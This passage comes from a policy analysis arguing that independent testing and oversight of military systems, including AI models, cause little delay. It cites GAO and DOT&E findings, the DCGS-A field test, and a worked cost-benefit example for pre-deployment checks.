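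The evidence, however, suggests that testing causes little delay. GAO studied DOT&E's oversight in 2015 and found few serious disputes with program offices and only limited increases in cost and schedule. DOT&E's own analysis found that faults discovered in tests caused much more delay than the tests did. DOT&E had an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the history of DCGS-A. The Army had a usable version about five months after the failed field test, and without that test analysts might have discovered the problem during a war.

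Weak oversight can also slow an agency down. The Joint Staff and the Air Force lost time in 2025 because the responsible AI council was not meeting. The Pentagon had originally described responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, since commanders are more likely to use a system they trust.

How much oversight delays adoption depends partly on whether agencies must wait for it. GAO's audit took about two years but delayed no purchases, because agencies could keep buying in the meantime. A test required before deployment does cause a delay. Suppose a model would save an agency $2 million a month, and an independent check takes one month and costs $500,000. Including the lost savings, the check costs $2.5 million. If catching a serious flaw before deployment saves $35 million, the check is worthwhile as long as it has more than about a 7% chance of catching one. The agency could reduce the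 cost by letting a small group use the model on low-risk work during the check.
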